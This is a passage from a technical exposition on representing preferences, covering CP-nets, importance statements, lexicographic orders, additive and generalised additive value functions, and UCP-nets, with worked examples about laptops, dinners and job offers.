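If the first outcome meets this condition, a sequence of improving flips leads from the second outcome to the first. If it does not, and the two outcomes differ, the second has the good value on some feature B where the first has the bad one. Starting the construction for acyclic CP-nets with B then gives a ranking that satisfies all the statements and places the second outcome above the first.

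In a pair that meets the condition, each feature allows three possibilities: both outcomes have the good value, both have the bad value, or only the better outcome has the good value. This gives 3ⁿ combinations for n features. The two outcomes are identical in 2ⁿ of these, so the statements settle 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ of the 2ⁿ(2ⁿ − 1)/2 pairs.

For three features, that is 27 − 8 = 19 of 28 pairs, and for ten it is 58,025 of 523,776, or about 11%. Each further feature roughly triples the number of settled pairs but quadruples the total, so with twenty features the share falls to 0.6%.

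The share is so small because a ceteris paribus statement compares outcomes that differ in a single feature. When the features are independent, a sequence of flips therefore only adds up gains and never weighs a gain on one feature against a loss on another. Boutilier and colleagues accept this, writing that such statements "do not imply a stance on specific value tradeoffs". Conditional statements settle more only because they give parent features priority over their children.

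A pair can also be left open simply because a statement is missing. If a diner ranks the soups but never mentions wine, no sequence of flips connects the dinners with white wine to those with red. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) calls this *strong incomparability*. It uses *weak incomparability* for pairs that belong to the same connected network of flips although no sequence leads from one to the other. One more ceteris paribus statement, about wine, would resolve the diner's strong incomparability. The laptop buyer's case is weak incomparability, and the buyer has already made every possible unconditional statement of that kind.

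### Saying that one feature matters more

People do have ordinary ways of talking about compromises, such as "the length of the journey matters more to me than the airline". Brafman and colleagues added statements like this to CP-nets and named the result *TCP-nets*, for "tradeoffs-enhanced". Suppose X and Y are independent of each other once the remaining features are fixed. X is *more important* than Y if, for every assignment w to the remaining features,

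xyw ≻ x′y′w whenever x is better than x′ given w,

for any values y and y′ of Y.

In the evening dress example, the statements about jacket, trousers and shirt left four pairs of outfits unranked. Adding that the jacket matters more than the trousers ranks three of them. Brafman and colleagues imagine that the only clean clothes are a black velvet jacket with white velvet trousers and a white silk jacket with black silk trousers, and that the speaker's wife forbids mixing velvet and silk. With a white shirt, which suits both combinations, the velvet outfit is better. The velvet outfit with a red shirt and the silk outfit with a white one remain unranked. They differ in three features, so the statement about jackets and trousers does not rank them directly, and no sequence of comparisons ranks them indirectly.

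Which of two features matters more can also depend on other features. Brafman and colleagues describe a smoker flying from Israel to a conference in the United States. On a daytime KLM flight, the smoker cares more about having a stop in Amsterdam than about flying business class, but on a daytime British Airways flight, business class matters more than a stop. On a British Airways night flight, having no stop matters more than getting the cheaper economy seat. The smoker has not expressed a view about KLM night flights, and a TCP-net can leave that case blank.

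Importance statements can contradict one another. If A matters more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, then having the good value only on A is better than having it only on B, which is better than having it only on C, which is better than having it only on A. Brafman and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. It uses a graph with an arrow from each parent to its child, from each more important feature to the less important one, and from each feature that affects a judgement of importance to the two features being compared. If the graph has no cycles, whatever the values of the features that affect importance, some ranking satisfies all the statements. We can construct it in the same way as for an acyclic CP-net, starting with a feature that no arrow points to. For the smoker there are four graphs to check, because the relative importance of stops and seats depends on the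 airline and the departure time, which have two values each.

The definition is strict when features have many values. If departure time matters more than the airline, then a slightly better time is worth switching from the best airline to the worst. Brafman and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that a traveller might accept a worse airline only if it was still among their favourites. They suggest merging the two features and ranking the combinations. McGeachie (2007), in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, replies that importance statements were supposed to make such merging unnecessary, and that people should be able to state preferences between "any gain on X outweighs any loss on Y" and a complete table of combinations. The criticism is fair, but McGeachie's alternative, statements such as "colour is five times as important as price", is no longer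 purely qualitative.

### Fixing fewer features

In the notation with a fixed set F, an importance statement is a ceteris paribus statement with one feature removed from F. Take a traveller who prefers a short journey (a₁) to a long one (a₂), a good airline (b₁) to a bad one (b₂), and an aisle seat (c₁) to a middle seat (c₂). The ordinary statement about the journey is

a₁ ▷ a₂ ‖ {airline, seat}.

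It does not rank a₁b₂c₁, a short journey with a bad airline, against a₂b₁c₁, a long journey with a good one, because the airlines differ. If the journey matters more than the airline, the statement becomes

a₁ ▷ a₂ ‖ {seat}.

Now the two outcomes only need to have the same seat, and both have an aisle seat. The first has a short journey and the second a long one, so a₁b₂c₁ ≻ a₂b₁c₁.

*Computational techniques for a simple theory of conditional preferences* (Wilson, 2011) develops a logic that covers both CP-nets and TCP-nets. Its statements, which Wilson first proposed in 2004, have the form "given u, x is better than x′, whatever the values of W", where W is any set of other features. F then contains every remaining feature. If W is always empty, the statements are the rows of a CP-net. TCP-nets need at most one feature in W. Fargier and Mengin treat conditional preference statements as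 the common core of CP-nets, their generalisations and the lexicographic orders discussed below.

McGeachie objects that someone who only wants to say that a₁b₂ is better than a₂b₁ has to say that a₁ is better than a₂ whatever the value of B, which also ranks three other pairs. But if the features are independent, the speaker has already ranked those pairs. Two of them differ only in A, and the third, a₁b₁ against a₂b₂, follows by transitivity. The objection matters when the preference over A depends on B, as for a diner who wants the wine to suit the soup. In that case the speaker can use a more general form, which Bienvenu and colleagues also cover, and compare the combinations directly:

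a₁b₂ ▷ a₂b₁ ‖ F,

where F contains all the other features.

Statements about two features at a time can still leave pairs of outcomes open. McGeachie works through an example with three independent features in which A matters more than B, and B more than C. The first importance statement raises the number of settled pairs from 19 to 22, and the second raises it to 27. The one pair still open is a₁b₂c₂ against a₂b₁c₁. For the traveller, this is a short journey with a bad airline and a middle seat against a long journey with a good airline and an aisle seat.

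McGeachie counts this as a defect, because the example was meant to express an order in which A always comes first. But there is a good reason to leave the pair open. Wilson (2012), in *Importance-based Semantics of Polynomial Comparative Preference Inference*, gives the good values of three features weights of 4, 3 and 2 and ranks the outcomes by their totals. The first feature is then more important than either of the others, but the other two together outweigh it, by 5 to 4. If the first weight is 6 instead, the first feature outweighs the other two together. Two people with these different weights could truthfully make the same importance statements and still disagree about the remaining pair.

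The traveller can settle the trade-off by leaving both the airline and the seat free, or by comparing the two outcomes directly. Bienvenu and colleagues describe *conditional importance networks*, which are made up of comparisons between sets of goods. A camper might say that if there is already a tent, a sleeping bag is better than a stove and a lamp together, with all other equipment the same. Brafman and colleagues left such statements out of TCP-nets because they thought people would not find it natural to compare the importance of more than two features.

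### Lexicographic orders

Suppose the laptop buyer makes ten statements, one for each upgrade in turn, and each statement fixes only the earlier upgrades. The first fixes nothing, so any laptop with the first upgrade is better than any laptop without it. This ranks 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs, about half of the total. The second fixes only the first upgrade and ranks half as many pairs, and the number keeps halving down to the tenth statement, which ranks 512. Together the statements rank all 523,776 pairs, each exactly once. The buyer prefers the same ten values as before, and the share of settled pairs rises from 11% to 100% only because F is smaller.

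The result is a *lexicographic order*, which ranks two outcomes by the first feature on which they differ, as a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. Wallace and Wilson (2009) point out in *Conditional lexicographic orders in constraint satisfaction problems* that such orders are easy to specify, allow very fast comparisons and always yield a single best option.

This ordering is decisive, but each feature can affect the comparison only when all the earlier ones are tied. A laptop with only the first upgrade is in 512th place, directly above the laptop with the other nine. If the first upgrade is a slightly brighter screen, few buyers would agree with that ranking. Adding features to W produces this effect gradually. With one feature in W, a gain on the feature the statement is about outweighs a loss on that one, and with three it outweighs losses on all three. When W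 contains all the later features, no combination of later gains can make up for a loss on the first.

Wallace and Wilson refer to this as the "overwhelming advantage" of the more important features, and their paper tries to soften it. In their example a customer is choosing between Naples and Helsinki, in spring or summer. The location comes first, but the customer likes Naples in spring and Helsinki in summer, and otherwise prefers spring. If the first comparison is about how good the location is for the season, the order is

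Naples in spring ≻ Helsinki in summer ≻ Helsinki in spring ≻ Naples in summer.

Neither city now has an overwhelming advantage, since Naples is in both the best holiday and the worst. But spring is no longer preferred all else being equal, because Helsinki is better in summer than in spring. The preference for spring applies only when the two locations suit their seasons equally well. A location that better suits its season now outweighs everything else, as the better city did before.

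A shorter F also makes statements more likely to contradict each other, as the job seeker's statements about pay and hours do under the simplest rule. The traveller cannot consistently say both that a short journey is better whatever the airline and that a good airline is better whatever the journey length, because only one feature can take priority.

### Whether to leave pairs open

One view is that a program should leave a pair of options unranked if the customer's statements do not settle it, since ranking them would attribute to the customer a preference they may not have. But Wilson, with recommender systems in mind, describes the usual inference as "rather weak" and warns that it can leave a huge number of options that no other option beats. A customer who has answered ten questions might still be shown 252 laptops.

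Wilson addresses this by assuming more about the customer. In the simplest version, the program considers only lexicographic rankings, although the order of the features and the preferences over their values may depend on the values of earlier features. It concludes whatever holds in every such ranking that satisfies the customer's statements. For inputs as general as importance statements, this takes polynomial time, while the usual inference probably cannot be done in polynomial time.

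Assuming that preferences are lexicographic leaves the laptop buyer's pair undecided, because each laptop has an upgrade that the other lacks and either upgrade could come first in the buyer's ranking. The assumption does settle McGeachie's last pair, because A must come first if A matters more than B and B more than C. But it ranks a₁b₂c₂ higher, which is wrong for the person with weights of 4, 3 and 2. That ranking depends entirely on the assumption, and the customer never said that their preferences were lexicographic.

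Asking more questions is safer, and the shop doesn't need a lexicographic order. Sorting ten upgrades by importance takes at most about 22 questions of the form "which of these two matters more to you?" For a buyer with room for five upgrades, the answers reduce the 252 laptops to the one with the five most important upgrades. Any other choice of five includes an upgrade that matters less than one it leaves out, so swapping the two is an improvement. The buyer never has to claim that the most important upgrade outweighs all the others together.

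More generally, these answers entail that one laptop is better than a different one exactly when, for every k, it has at least as many of the k most important upgrades. If the condition holds, we can turn the worse laptop into the better one by exchanging upgrades for more important ones and adding new ones. If it fails for some k, a buyer who cares almost equally about the top k upgrades and hardly at all about the rest would prefer the other laptop. The number of pairs that meet the condition is C(2n + 1, n) − 2ⁿ, where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from m.

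| Features | All pairs | Settled by ceteris paribus statements | Settled if the person also ranks the features by importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 19 (68%) | 27 (96%) |
| 5 | 496 | 211 (43%) | 430 (87%) |
| 10 | 523,776 | 58,025 (11%) | 351,692 (67%) |
| 20 | about 550 billion | about 3.5 billion (0.6%) | about 269 billion (49%) |

The ranking is most useful when the upgrades all cost the same. If the most important one costs as much as the next two together, the buyer has to compare one upgrade with two, which the ranking does not cover. The shop would do better to ask about that trade-off once it knows which laptops the buyer can afford. The buyer may be able to answer one such question directly. But with ten upgrades the ranking leaves 172,084 pairs open, and the buyer would need some idea of how much each upgrade is worth to settle them all.

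## When preferences can be written as a sum over features

The laptop buyer could settle the remaining pairs by giving each upgrade a number and comparing totals. If a brighter screen is worth 6, a bigger battery 4 and a better camera 3, then the battery and camera together are worth 7, which is more than the screen.

An *additive value function* is a value function of the form

v(o) = v₁(o₁) + v₂(o₂) + … + vₙ(oₙ),

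where oᵢ is the value of feature i in the outcome o, so each term depends on one feature. Some definitions, such as the one in Murofushi (1996), in *Choquet integral models and the multiattribute utility theory*, also multiply each term by a weight. This changes nothing, because the weight times the term is itself a function of the one feature. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, treat the additive value function as the central model for decisions with several criteria. Boutilier and colleagues note that in some engineering design problems it is common simply to assume that the model holds and ask the user for the weights.

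An order is additive if at least one of its value functions is a sum over features. Someone who ranks rectangular gardens by area multiplies length by width, but log(length) + log(width) gives the same ranking, so the order is additive.

### What a sum implies

Take any set of features X, let Y be the rest, and write v_X and v_Y for the sums of their terms. Then

xy ≽ x′y exactly when v_X(x) + v_Y(y) ≥ v_X(x′) + v_Y(y),
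which holds exactly when v_X(x) ≥ v_X(x′).

When two outcomes have the same values for the features in Y, the terms for Y cancel in the comparison of their sums, so the ranking of the assignments to X is the same whatever values Y takes. Since X could be any set of features, every set is preferentially independent of the rest, which is mutual preferential independence. A diner whose preference between wines depends on the soup therefore has no additive value function.

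It is not enough for each single feature to be independent. Suppose a camper may or may not have a sleeping bag, a stove and a pan. Write 1 for having an item and 0 for not having it, in that order, so that 101 means the bag and the pan. The camper's ranking is

111 ≻ 011 ≻ 101 ≻ 110 ≻ 100 ≻ 010 ≻ 001 ≻ 000.

Each item is worth having whatever else is in the rucksack, so each feature is independent of the other two. But no sum can represent the ranking, because 100 ≻ 010 requires the bag to add more than the stove, and 011 ≻ 101 requires the stove to add more than the bag. A camper could reasonably have this ranking, preferring to be warm at night without a pan and to have hot meals from the stove with one. The pair {bag, stove} therefore depends on the pan, although neither item does so on its own. The other two pairs also depend on the remaining item, since the single items rank as bag,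 stove, pan, while the two-item sets would require the opposite order of worth.

Of the 48 strict rankings of the eight outcomes in which each item is worth having, only 12 are additive. These come from the six possible orders of the three items by worth, with two cases for each order: the most valuable item either outweighs the other two together or does not.

### The theorem for three or more features

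The interesting question is whether mutual preferential independence is enough for an additive value function. Fishburn and Wakker report that Leontief and Samuelson each showed that it is when there are at least three goods. Debreu (2013), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, first published in 1960, did not need the derivatives that they had used. The theorem has since become slightly more general, and Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives a version with these conditions:

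- The person has a complete and transitive order over all combinations of the features' values.
- At least three features are *essential*, meaning that a change in that feature alone sometimes makes an outcome better or worse.
- The features are mutually preferentially independent.
- The values of each feature have no gaps, like the numbers in an interval, and preferences are *continuous*, so that if o ≻ o′, outcomes close enough to o and o′ have the same ranking.

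An additive value function then exists, and it is continuous.

In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey started a second line of work, which replaces the last condition with two about trade-offs. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set it out in a 1971 book. *Restricted solvability* requires that if an outcome ranks between two others that differ only in one feature, setting that feature to some value gives an outcome exactly as good as the first. The *Archimedean* condition rules out improvements that are infinitely small compared with others, so enough equal steps always get past any given point. Both conditions hold whenever Debreu's do, but the reverse is not true. Wakker proved that the resulting value function is continuous when preferences are, which the 1971 book had not shown, and concluded that this algebraic approach is the more general one.

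Independence alone does not guarantee that preferences can be written as a sum over features. In a lexicographic order over salary, then holiday, then journey time, each set of features is independent of the rest, but no amount of holiday makes up for losing a penny of salary. If all three features can take any value in an interval, the order has no value function, for the reason given in Debreu's 1954 example. But a lexicographic order over ten upgrades, each either included or not, has an additive value function in which the upgrades add 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1.

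The proof uses the conditions about gaps and continuity, but an additive value function can exist without them. Wakker points out that observations can never refute continuity by itself, but gives an example in which they refute a combination of conditions without refuting any one of them. An experimenter who finds such a pattern can't conclude from it that independence has failed.

The proofs also rely on every combination of values being available, an assumption that can be objectionable in some contexts, as *The Separability Theorems* (2017), a chapter of John Broome's *Weighing Goods*, discusses. Wakker (1991), in *Additive Representations on Rank-Ordered Sets. I. The Algebraic Approach*, shows how independence becomes harder to detect without it. Suppose that there are four features and only four outcomes, which rank as

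(1, 1, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 1, −1, 1) ≻ (0, 0, −1, 1) ≻ (0, 0, 0, 0).

The first comparison favours (0, 0) over (−1, 1) on the last two features, and the last comparison favours the reverse. An analyst who checks independence by changing one shared value at a time misses this reversal, because the intermediate outcomes do not exist.

### Building a scale from equal trade-offs

The proof of the theorem works like an interview. Suppose a job seeker cares about salary, holiday and the journey to work. The interviewer fixes the journey at 40 minutes and asks what salary with 20 days' holiday would be exactly as good as £30,000 with 25 days. The job seeker says £32,000. The interviewer then asks what salary with 20 days would be as good as £32,000 with 25 days, and she says £34,500. The interviewer repeats the question with £34,500, and she says £37,500.

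Each rise in salary makes up for losing the same five days of holiday, so in an additive value function every rise must add the same amount. Theorists call such a series of values a *standard sequence*. If £30,000 scores 0 and those five days count as one unit, the four salaries score 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rises get larger in pounds because extra money matters less to her as her salary goes up.

By independence, her answers would have been the same with a 30-minute journey. But the interviewer could also have used the journey as the yardstick, and it isn't obvious that this would give the same scale. Write s₀, s₁ and s₂ for the first three salaries, h₀ and h₁ for 20 and 25 days of holiday, and j₀ and j₁ for journeys of 40 and 30 minutes. Suppose that the rise from s₀ to s₁ also makes up exactly for the longer journey, so that s₁ with j₀ is as good as s₀ with j₁. The rise from s₁ to s₂ should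 then make up for it too. It does, because

s₂h₀j₀ ∼ s₁h₁j₀ ∼ s₀h₁j₁ ∼ s₁h₀j₁.

The first step in the chain is her second answer about holiday. The next step uses what she said about the journey, now with 25 days of holiday in both jobs. The last step is her first answer about holiday, with the short journey in both jobs. The two ends of the chain have the same holiday, so s₂ with the long journey is as good as s₁ with the short one.

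The same kind of argument shows that steps on all three features form one grid. A job that is two steps up in salary, one in holiday and one in journey time is worth 4, and it is exactly as good as any other job worth 4. The interviewer can then repeat the process with half steps and quarter steps, because the values have no gaps and there is always a salary exactly halfway between two others on the scale. The Archimedean condition ensures that the steps reach every salary, so each job lies between points on finer and finer grids, which determines its number.

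### What the numbers mean

The interviewer made only two kinds of arbitrary choice: which value of each feature scores 0, and which trade-off counts as one unit. The preferences determine everything else. If v₁, …, vₙ and w₁, …, wₙ are two sets of terms for the same order, then

wᵢ = a·vᵢ + bᵢ for every feature i,

where a is positive and the same for all features, and each bᵢ can be any number.

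This is much less freedom than an ordinary value function has, since any increasing transformation of an ordinary value function represents the same preferences. Differences between values of a feature are now meaningful, even without questions about lotteries. The rise from £30,000 to £37,500 is worth three times as much as five days of holiday in every additive value function for this job seeker. The differences measure how much of one feature she would give up for another. They need not measure how much pleasure each step gives her, and using them to rank lotteries requires a further condition.

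A feature's weight depends on the scale used for that feature, so an analyst can double the weight on salary and halve the salary scale without changing any comparison. Statements such as "salary is three times as important as holiday" therefore make sense only with ranges attached, such as £30,000 to £37,500 for salary and 20 to 25 days for holiday. If the best job on offer paid £60,000, salary would need a larger weight even though the job seeker's preferences had not changed.

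When each feature has only a few possible values, the ranking can leave much more freedom in choosing the numbers. Suppose three upgrades add 4, 3 and 2. The numbers 40, 39 and 2 rank the eight laptops the same way, because the upgrades keep their order and the first is still worth less than the other two together. Yet the third upgrade is worth half as much as the first in one version and a twentieth as much in the other. Ties can remove this freedom, since a buyer who finds the three upgrades equally good must give them all the same number. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* examines the conditions under which finite lists still give a unique scale.

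### Checking independence two features at a time

For ten features, mutual preferential independence requires each of the 1,022 sets that are neither empty nor complete to be preferentially independent of the remaining features. Only the ten sets of nine features need checking, because every smaller set is an intersection of those, and intersections of independent sets are independent. But each check is hard, because it means judging whether a ranking over nine features at once would change with the tenth.

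A theorem that W. M. Gorman published in 1968 makes it possible to ask much easier questions. Suppose two sets of features overlap, neither contains the other, and each is independent of the features outside it. If the values are rich enough and every feature matters whatever values the others take, then other sets are independent too, including the union of the two sets, their intersection, and the set of features in exactly one of them.

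An analyst can therefore choose one feature, say salary, and check only the pairs that contain it. If {salary, holiday} and {salary, journey} are independent, so is {holiday, journey}, the set of features that appear in only one of the two pairs. Every larger set is a union of overlapping pairs, so it is independent too. Ten features need nine checks, each on a trade-off between two features.

The job seeker's trade-offs show why this works. Suppose that at salary s₀ five more days of holiday exactly make up for the longer journey, so s₀h₁j₀ ∼ s₀h₀j₁. Let s₁ again be the salary that makes up for the five days. Then s₁h₀j₀ ∼ s₀h₁j₀ ∼ s₀h₀j₁, which means that the rise from s₀ to s₁ makes up for the longer journey as well. It follows that

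s₁h₁j₀ ∼ s₀h₁j₁ ∼ s₁h₀j₁.

So holiday and journey trade off at s₁ just as they did at s₀. The argument relies only on the independence of the two pairs that include salary, and taking smaller steps extends the result to other salaries.

Fishburn and Wakker describe another way to see the result, starting from a value function F(a, b, c). If the first two features are independent of the third, we can summarise them in one number and combine it with the third, so that F(a, b, c) = G(H(a, b), c). If the last two are also independent of the first, then F(a, b, c) = K(a, M(b, c)). We can therefore combine either pair first and get the same value, just as (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). Nineteenth-century mathematicians had already shown that, under certain regularity conditions, the only functions with this property are increasing functions of a sum F₁(a) + F₂(b) + F₃(c).

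The shortcut has limits. It needs the strict form of independence that we have been using, in which a preference may not turn into a tie when other features change. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) constructs examples in which Gorman's theorem fails for a weaker form. It can also fail when the features have only two values each. In the order

111 ≻ 101 ≻ 110 ≻ 011 ≻ 100 ≻ 010 ≻ 001 ≻ 000,

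the pair of the first and second features is independent of the third, and the pair of the first and third is independent of the second. But the second feature outweighs the third when the first is absent (010 ≻ 001), and the third outweighs the second when the first is present (101 ≻ 110). An analyst who checked only the pairs that contain the first feature would wrongly conclude that the order was additive.

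### When there are only two features

With two features, mutual preferential independence requires only that each is independent of the other, which leaves trade-offs almost unrestricted. Suppose a collector gives a collection 1 point for each cup, 1 for each saucer, and 1 more for each cup-and-saucer pair. More cups are better however many saucers there are, and the same holds for saucers, so each feature is independent of the other. The table gives the totals for some collections.

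| | 1 saucer | 4 saucers | 8 saucers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cups | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| 10 cups | 12 | 18 | 26 |
| 14 cups | 16 | 22 | 30 |

The collector values 4 cups with 4 saucers the same as 10 cups with 1 saucer (12), and 4 cups with 8 saucers the same as 14 cups with 1 saucer (16). If value were a sum of one term for cups and one for saucers, these two ties would make 10 cups with 8 saucers exactly as good as 14 cups with 4 saucers. The collector prefers the first by 26 to 22, so no additive value function fits.

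The condition that the collector violates is the *Thomsen condition*. For any values a₁, a₂, a₃ of one feature and b₁, b₂, b₃ of the other,

if a₂b₁ ∼ a₁b₂ and a₁b₃ ∼ a₃b₁, then a₂b₃ ∼ a₃b₂.

Every additive order satisfies this condition. If we write the two ties as equations and add them, the terms for a₁ and b₁ appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves the third tie. The version with "at least as good as" in place of each tie is called *double cancellation*, after this step.

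The condition is named after Gerhard Thomsen, who worked on a problem in geometry in the 1920s. Combinations of two features can be drawn as points in a plane, with one family of lines for constant values of each feature and a curve through each set of equally good points. An additive value function stretches the two axes so that all these indifference curves become parallel straight lines. Debreu based his theorem on Thomsen's result, which characterises three families of parallel lines. If both features are essential and have no gaps, and preferences are continuous, independence and the Thomsen condition together are enough for an additive value function to exist.

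A third feature makes the extra condition unnecessary because the other two features can each be traded off against it. Suppose the collector also wants teaspoons, each worth 1. An extra cup is worth two teaspoons when there is a spare saucer and only one when there isn't, so the trade-off between cups and teaspoons depends on the saucers. The interaction between cups and saucers therefore violates independence, which it did not do when they were the only two features.

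Murofushi proves a general result of this kind for *Choquet integrals*, value functions that give a weight to every group of features as well as to single ones. The collector's rule is an example, with weights of 1 for cups, 1 for saucers and 3 for both. With two features that matter, independence holds even if the pair's weight is not the sum of the separate weights. With three or more, and enough overlap between the scales, it holds only if each group's weight is the sum of its members' weights.

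Real choices often mix features that vary smoothly with others that have only a few values. In medical decisions, for example, money and length of life vary smoothly but states of health do not. Gonzales (2013), in *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, shows that if three features are rich enough for any change elsewhere to have an exact compensation on each of them, and the Archimedean condition holds, then independence is enough for preferences to be written as a sum, however few values the other features have. The proof builds the scale on the rich features and then adds the others one at a time. For example, a company car is worth whatever rise in salary would make up for not having one, and independence ensures that the car's value on this scale is the same at every salary.

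If only two features are rich, they must also satisfy the Thomsen condition. Gonzales constructs an order that meets the independence condition but violates the Thomsen condition, using three features, the third of which has just two values. Adding a third feature therefore lets independence guarantee the Thomsen condition only if that feature's values are finely graded enough.

When only one feature is rich, even the Thomsen condition does not guarantee that preferences can be written as a sum. In Gonzales's example, one feature can be any number x, and the other has four levels. The first three levels add 0, 2 and 4 to x. The fourth adds 6 when x is an even number, 6.5 when it is odd, and something in between otherwise. The Thomsen condition only compares the amounts the fourth level adds at values of x that are 2 or 4 apart. These amounts are equal, so the condition holds. But the amount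 is not the same for every x, and comparisons at x = 0 and x = 0.5 are enough to rule out a sum.

### When every feature has a short list of values

The laptop buyer's ten upgrades and the eight dinners have no rich features. In such cases, independence does not guarantee that preferences can be written as a sum, even when there are many features. This was discovered through a question about probability.

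Bruno de Finetti asked when a ranking of events by likelihood can be represented by a probability. One requirement is that if A is more likely than B, adding to both an event that overlaps with neither does not change their order. De Finetti conjectured that for finitely many possibilities, this requirement and a few obvious ones are sufficient. The problem has the same form as the laptop buyer's. Each elementary possibility is a feature with two values, since an event either includes it or does not. De Finetti's requirement is mutual preferential independence, and the probabilities are the numbers in the sum.

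The conjecture is true for up to four possibilities, but in 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with five. We can build one of the same kind with five upgrades, A to E. We give them the numbers 4, 8, 5, 9 and 10 and rank the 32 possible laptops by their totals. No three laptops have the same total, and only four pairs tie if we ignore upgrades that both laptops share. The buyer breaks those ties as follows.

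| Total | Less preferred | More preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | D | A and C |
| 13 | B and C | A and D |
| 14 | A and E | C and D |
| 18 | A, C and D | B and E |

The resulting order satisfies mutual preferential independence. Adding the same upgrade to two laptops raises both totals equally, so the higher total stays higher, and the buyer breaks a tie the same way whatever upgrades the laptops share. But no sum can represent the order. The middle and last columns each contain A, C and D twice each and B and E once each, so their grand totals are equal whatever numbers we give the upgrades. A sum that represented the order would have to give each entry in the last column a higher value than the entry beside it, which would make the last column's grand total higher.

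Such orders are exceptions. Every other way of breaking the four ties gives an additive order, except reversing all four choices. If we count orders that differ only in the names of the elements as the same, 546 strict orders on the subsets of five elements satisfy de Finetti's requirement, and 516 of them are additive.

The two-column argument generalizes to any two lists of m outcomes in which each value of each feature appears the same number of times in both. If every outcome in the first list except the last is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then the last must not be better than its counterpart. With m = 2, this *cancellation condition* is independence. Double cancellation is a case with m = 3, and the five upgrades violate the condition for m = 4. When each feature has finitely many values, a preference order is additive exactly when it satisfies the condition for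 every m. Wakker remarks that because this is an infinite series of axioms, there is no straightforward way to test it.

For any given number of features, only finitely many of the conditions matter. For strict orders on the subsets of n elements, earlier work had shown that when n is at least five, the conditions up to some m between n − 1 and n + 1 are enough, and that m = 4 suffices when n = 5. Peter Fishburn conjectured that n − 1 is always enough. *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture*, by Conder and Slinko, shows that seven elements require conditions up to at least m = 7. So no fixed test, such as independence plus double cancellation, works for every number of features.

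A program can look for the numbers directly instead of checking the conditions. Each of the buyer's comparisons becomes a linear inequality, so "A and C are better than D" becomes a + c > d. Standard linear programming methods either find numbers that satisfy all the inequalities or find a group of comparisons that add up to a contradiction, as the four in the table do. They take polynomial time in the number of comparisons. If there is a contradiction, the program can show the buyer the few comparisons responsible, and the buyer may notice a mistake in one of the answers. If the buyer stands by them all, a sum with one term per upgrade can't represent those preferences.

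## Sums over overlapping groups of features

It took four comparisons to rule out a sum with one term per upgrade for the buyer with five upgrades. Two are enough to rule out such a sum for the diner, because the ranking of the wines reverses when the soup changes. The diner's value function can still be a sum of small terms, but one term has to depend on both the soup and the wine.

A *generalised additive value function* is a value function of the form

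v(o) = f₁(o[G₁]) + f₂(o[G₂]) + … + fₖ(o[Gₖ]),

where each G is a group of features, o[G] stands for the values that o gives to the features in that group, and the groups may overlap. Peter Fishburn studied sums of this kind in 1967, for preferences between lotteries. Bacchus and Grove noted in 1995 that other researchers were using them without explaining them in terms of independence.

The form on its own excludes nothing, since one group may contain every feature, and its term is then the full table of outcomes. It becomes useful when the groups are small. A CP-net suggests a choice of groups, with one for each feature together with its parents. For the dinner, this gives

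v = f(main course) + f(main course, soup) + f(soup, wine).

These three tables hold 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 numbers, two more than there are dinners, but tables like these save space when there are more features. Twenty two-valued features in a chain need 78 numbers instead of 1,048,576.

We could merge the main course's table into the table for the main course and the soup, which would leave eight numbers. Boutilier and colleagues keep such tables separate because each then has a simple meaning. The soup's table holds the value of each soup given the main course, which an interviewer can ask about.

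### The dinner in numbers

Meat gets 3 points and fish gets none. A soup gets 2 points if the diner prefers it with the main course served, and a wine gets 1 point if the diner prefers it with the soup served.

| Main course | Soup | Wine | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meat | fish soup | white | 3 + 2 + 1 | 6 |
| meat | fish soup | red | 3 + 2 + 0 | 5 |
| meat | vegetable soup | red | 3 + 0 + 1 | 4 |
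| meat | vegetable soup | white | 3 + 0 + 0 | 3 |
| fish | vegetable soup | red | 0 + 2 + 1 | 3 |
| fish | vegetable soup | white | 0 + 2 + 0 | 2 |
| fish | fish soup | white | 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 |
| fish | fish soup | red | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

The totals agree with all 27 comparisons that the diner's five statements entail, and they tie the two dinners that no sequence of flips connects. If meat is worth 3.5, the meat dinner in the middle of the table scores higher, 3.5 to 3. If meat is worth 2.5, the fish dinner scores higher, 3 to 2.5. These are the only two strict rankings that satisfy the net, so changing the value of meat is enough to produce either one.

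However, not every value for meat fits the diner's preferences. If meat is worth 1 point, a dinner of meat, vegetable soup and red wine scores 2, and the same dinner with fish instead of meat scores 3. This contradicts the diner's statement that meat is better than fish, all else being equal. With fish soup, meat still scores higher, by 4 to 1 if the wine is white. The ranking of the main courses now depends on the soup, although the groups in the sum have not changed.

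If we keep the vegetable soup and change fish to meat, the dinner loses the 2 points for having the right soup, so the gain on the main course has to be larger than 2. The wine's point stays the same, because the right wine depends only on the soup, which hasn't changed. By the same reasoning, the right soup has to be worth more than the right wine. Any three positive numbers that decrease from main course to soup to wine therefore satisfy the net. The order of the two dinners that the net leaves unranked depends on whether the main course's number is larger than the other two together.

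### The general condition

Suppose a feature X changes from x′ to x while everything else stays the same. Only X's own term and the terms of its children can change. Let u be the values of X's parents. The sum satisfies the CP-net if, whenever the row for u ranks x above x′,

f(x, u) − f(x′, u) > Σ [f(y, x′, z) − f(y, x, z)],

where the sum runs over the children Y of X, y is the value of Y, and z gives the values of Y's other parents. The left side is what X's own term gains, and the right side is what the children's terms lose. The inequality has to hold for all values of the children and of their other parents, apart from any that u already fixes. The condition is also necessary, because each of these inequalities compares the totals of two outcomes that the row ranks.

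Boutilier and colleagues call an acyclic graph with tables of numbers that meet this condition a *UCP-net*. Checking the condition means going through every combination of values around a feature, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of children and their other parents. They offer a quicker test that uses only the gaps between two entries in the same row of a table. A feature passes if the smallest gap in its own table is at least as large as the sum of the largest gaps in its children's tables. In the dinner example, the gaps are 3 for the main course, 2 for the soup and 1 for the wine, so every feature passes.

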